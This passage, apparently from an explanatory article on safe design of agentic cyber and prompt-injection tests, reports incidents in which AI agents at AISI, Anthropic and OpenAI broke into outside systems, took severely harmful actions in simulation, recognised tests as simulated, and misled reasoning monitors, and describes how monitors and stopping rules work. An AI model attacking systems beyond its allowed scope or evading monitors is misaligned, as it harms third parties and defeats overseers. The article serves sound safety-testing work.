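Testers can reduce several of these drawbacks. Blocking an email would end an attack that depends on a reply, but a local mail server can accept the message, confirm delivery and send a prepared answer. The agent carries on as if the email had gone out, and the testers record an attempted leak. Expiring credentials mainly affect delayed attacks, such as the planted rule that sends out Dana's payment summaries two weeks later. If the email login has expired by then, the attack fails even if the agent does nothing to resist it. Testers can prevent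 this by issuing fresh credentials for each session.

Invented addresses ending in ".example" can't belong to a real company because that ending is reserved, but an agent may infer from them that it is in a test. If testers register an ordinary-looking domain instead, the name stays realistic and anything sent there reaches only them.

Owning the accounts used in a test, as the researchers did in the live OpenClaw study, doesn't give testers consent from the company that runs the service or the people who receive the agent's emails. If Dana's firm agrees to a live test, its agreement doesn't cover its printing supplier or email provider. In AISI's case, the agents approached the open-source project on GitHub, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. If testers can't ask everyone an agent might contact, they have to limit whom it can contact.

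Results from a simulated copy may not apply to the real system, and building the copy more carefully may not fix this. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, where Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real internet. Checking directly whether they apply would mean repeating the experiment on real systems.

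Realism and safety don't always conflict. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during these tests could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran in a production framework with the production system prompt. Tests of a finished product need that configuration anyway, so the conflict is sharper in tests of the model alone. The figure comes from OpenAI's own models, and even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk, so the network still needs to be closed.

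### Monitoring and stopping a run

Attack tests are hard to monitor because the intended behaviour looks alarming. Irregular says that existing tools flag most of the legitimate attacks in its simulations. A monitor for injection tests would have the same problem if it looked for harmful actions, since a successful attack is supposed to produce one. It would do better to check which addresses the agent tries to contact. In a closed environment, any attempt to contact an address outside the approved list is a reason to stop the test, even if the action looks harmless.

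This kind of alert exposed AISI's incident, when a general security system noticed unusual data leaving the network. Staff ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert, but the agents' activity had begun three days before it. A monitor watching the runs could have caught the activity sooner. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would also have given a live monitor plenty of time.

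A model's reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, the live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a set of monitors that review the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled them too. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Both companies tested on incidents they already understood, which is easier than catching a new one.

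Testers also need a rule for responding to alerts. OpenAI's responders saw the warning in June and let the run continue. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects staff paged about a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a system to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

The agent should also have a way to stop. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

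Testers should decide in advance how to score a stopped run. If they stop it because the agent tried to send the customer list, the attack has succeeded. If they stop it for an unrelated reason, the outcome is unknown, and counting it as a failed attack would make the attack success rate too low.

### Changes since the incidents

Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly halted its internal tests. Reuters reported on 31 August that external testing had resumed with new safeguards. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company set requirements that partners must meet before testing unreleased models without cyber filters, and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. The initial agreement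 runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

OpenAI is restricting outbound traffic from its research systems to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk tests must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. These tests can't have direct or indirect internet access and may use only a cached service, which lets agents read some web content.

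AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access, which used to be the default for this kind of cyber test. It is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended. The company Irregular plans to recheck invented names before every run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time. It also plans to agree each test's set-up more clearly with its customers, and is preparing a white paper on how to run such tests safely.

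On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remained. It published its views on technical best practice for frontier AI developers on 12 October, and an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack on the open-source project on 23 October. It has also studied this behaviour in simulation, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type more often than earlier OpenAI models.
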